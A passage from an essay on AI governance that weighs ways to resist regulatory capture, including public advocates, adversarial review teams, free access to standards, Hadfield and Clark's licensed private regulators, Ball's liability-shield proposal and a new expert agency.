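In AI, tripartism would mean showing unreleased test results to people outside both government and the company. Each extra reader makes it more likely that a trade secret, or a way around a model's safeguards, will leak. The government might also pick a group that never causes trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss two ways to prevent this. Political parties could name the groups they would choose in their election platforms, or every citizen could receive a voucher to fund a group. Neither would stop a group from also taking grants from developers.

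Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". *Self-interest and responsive regulation* objects that they underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their remedies are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. This warning is fair for any group with its own agenda, but it applies at least as much when the regulator deals only with the company.

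A government could fund an office to argue for the public in AI proceedings, so the office would not need grants. Many American states already pay for one that represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. An office of ten people might cost $3 million a year. Legislators could weaken it by cutting its budget or appointing someone friendly to developers, as they could with the regulator.

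Regulators could also use experts' opposing biases by having two teams review the same evidence and requiring one to argue that a test is too weak. Insurers could help recruit the critical team, since they pay for accidents and have pushed for tough standards in other industries. Developers could use the disagreement to delay a decision, so the review would need a deadline.

Outsiders can contest a standard only if they can read it. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards from the International Organization for Standardization, under a licence that barred them from sharing the documents. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that European law accepts as a way to comply with it.

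### Private regulators or a new agency

Hadfield and Clark want governments to license private regulators and require every developer to hire one. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee. Elected governments would decide how much risk is acceptable. Hadfield and Clark think officials now leave that choice too often to industry committees. The private regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to meet the government's goals. They could attract investors and engineers that a public agency could not, and each would have a reason to report a rival that cheated. The government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand companies.

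Developers could still shop for a lenient regulator, as the plants in Gujarat did. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would lose their licences if they did not achieve the government's goals, so they would compete on cost rather than leniency. This could work for driverless cars, because the government can count crashes. The argument is less convincing for their own example of biological weapons, where a regulator would have to give a group of experts "high confidence" that terrorists could not misuse a model. Until an attack happened, the experts would have nothing to count, so they might not notice that the most popular regulator had the easiest tests.

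Assigning private regulators to companies at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to make private regulators better. Hadfield and Clark accept that the market may not work if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. They also cite the credit rating agencies and the 737 MAX as warnings of what happens when governments fail to supervise private checkers.

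Ball prefers private oversight because he expects a central regulator to be captured by other interest groups as well as AI developers. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may want to restrict AI that competes with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to check its work. A single powerful agency would give them one place to lobby. He also expects Congress to underfund the agency. The bureau that enforces limits on chip exports to China, for example, has outdated computer systems and too little money, even though the limits often have support from both parties.

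Under one proposal, if the government revokes a private certifier's licence for negligence, every developer it certified loses protection from lawsuits over what users do with the developer's models. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

A government might hesitate to revoke the licence of a body used by four of the five largest developers, as it does before letting a large bank fail, because revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. The developers would then have captured the body by making it too important to punish. The plan would also reduce the number of lawsuits, giving courts fewer chances to force companies to hand over documents. Ball limits this loss by keeping developers liable if they are reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. His licensing commission would be another target for lobbyists, though he would give it only narrow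 powers.

Supporters of a new expert agency can point out that both private plans still need one. Hadfield and Clark say governments would have to hire more technical experts to judge the private regulators. If the government has to employ these people anyway, they could test some models themselves and maintain their skills through practice. An agency also has no clients to lose, can have the power to block a dangerous model, and answers to legislators and courts.

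Critics of capture have worried most about agencies that oversee a single industry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. An agency responsible for several industries would be harder for any one of them to dominate. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that this, like rotating staff, makes cooperation harder. AI specialists would also have to compete for money with people who test cars or medicines.

An agency could also use private testers but assign them at random, so that developers couldn't choose their own. It would also repeat some tests with its own staff and show the results to a public advocate. A developer would then have to influence several organisations to hide a bad result. The extra checks would take time, though, and the delay would be hardest on a startup waiting to sell its first model.
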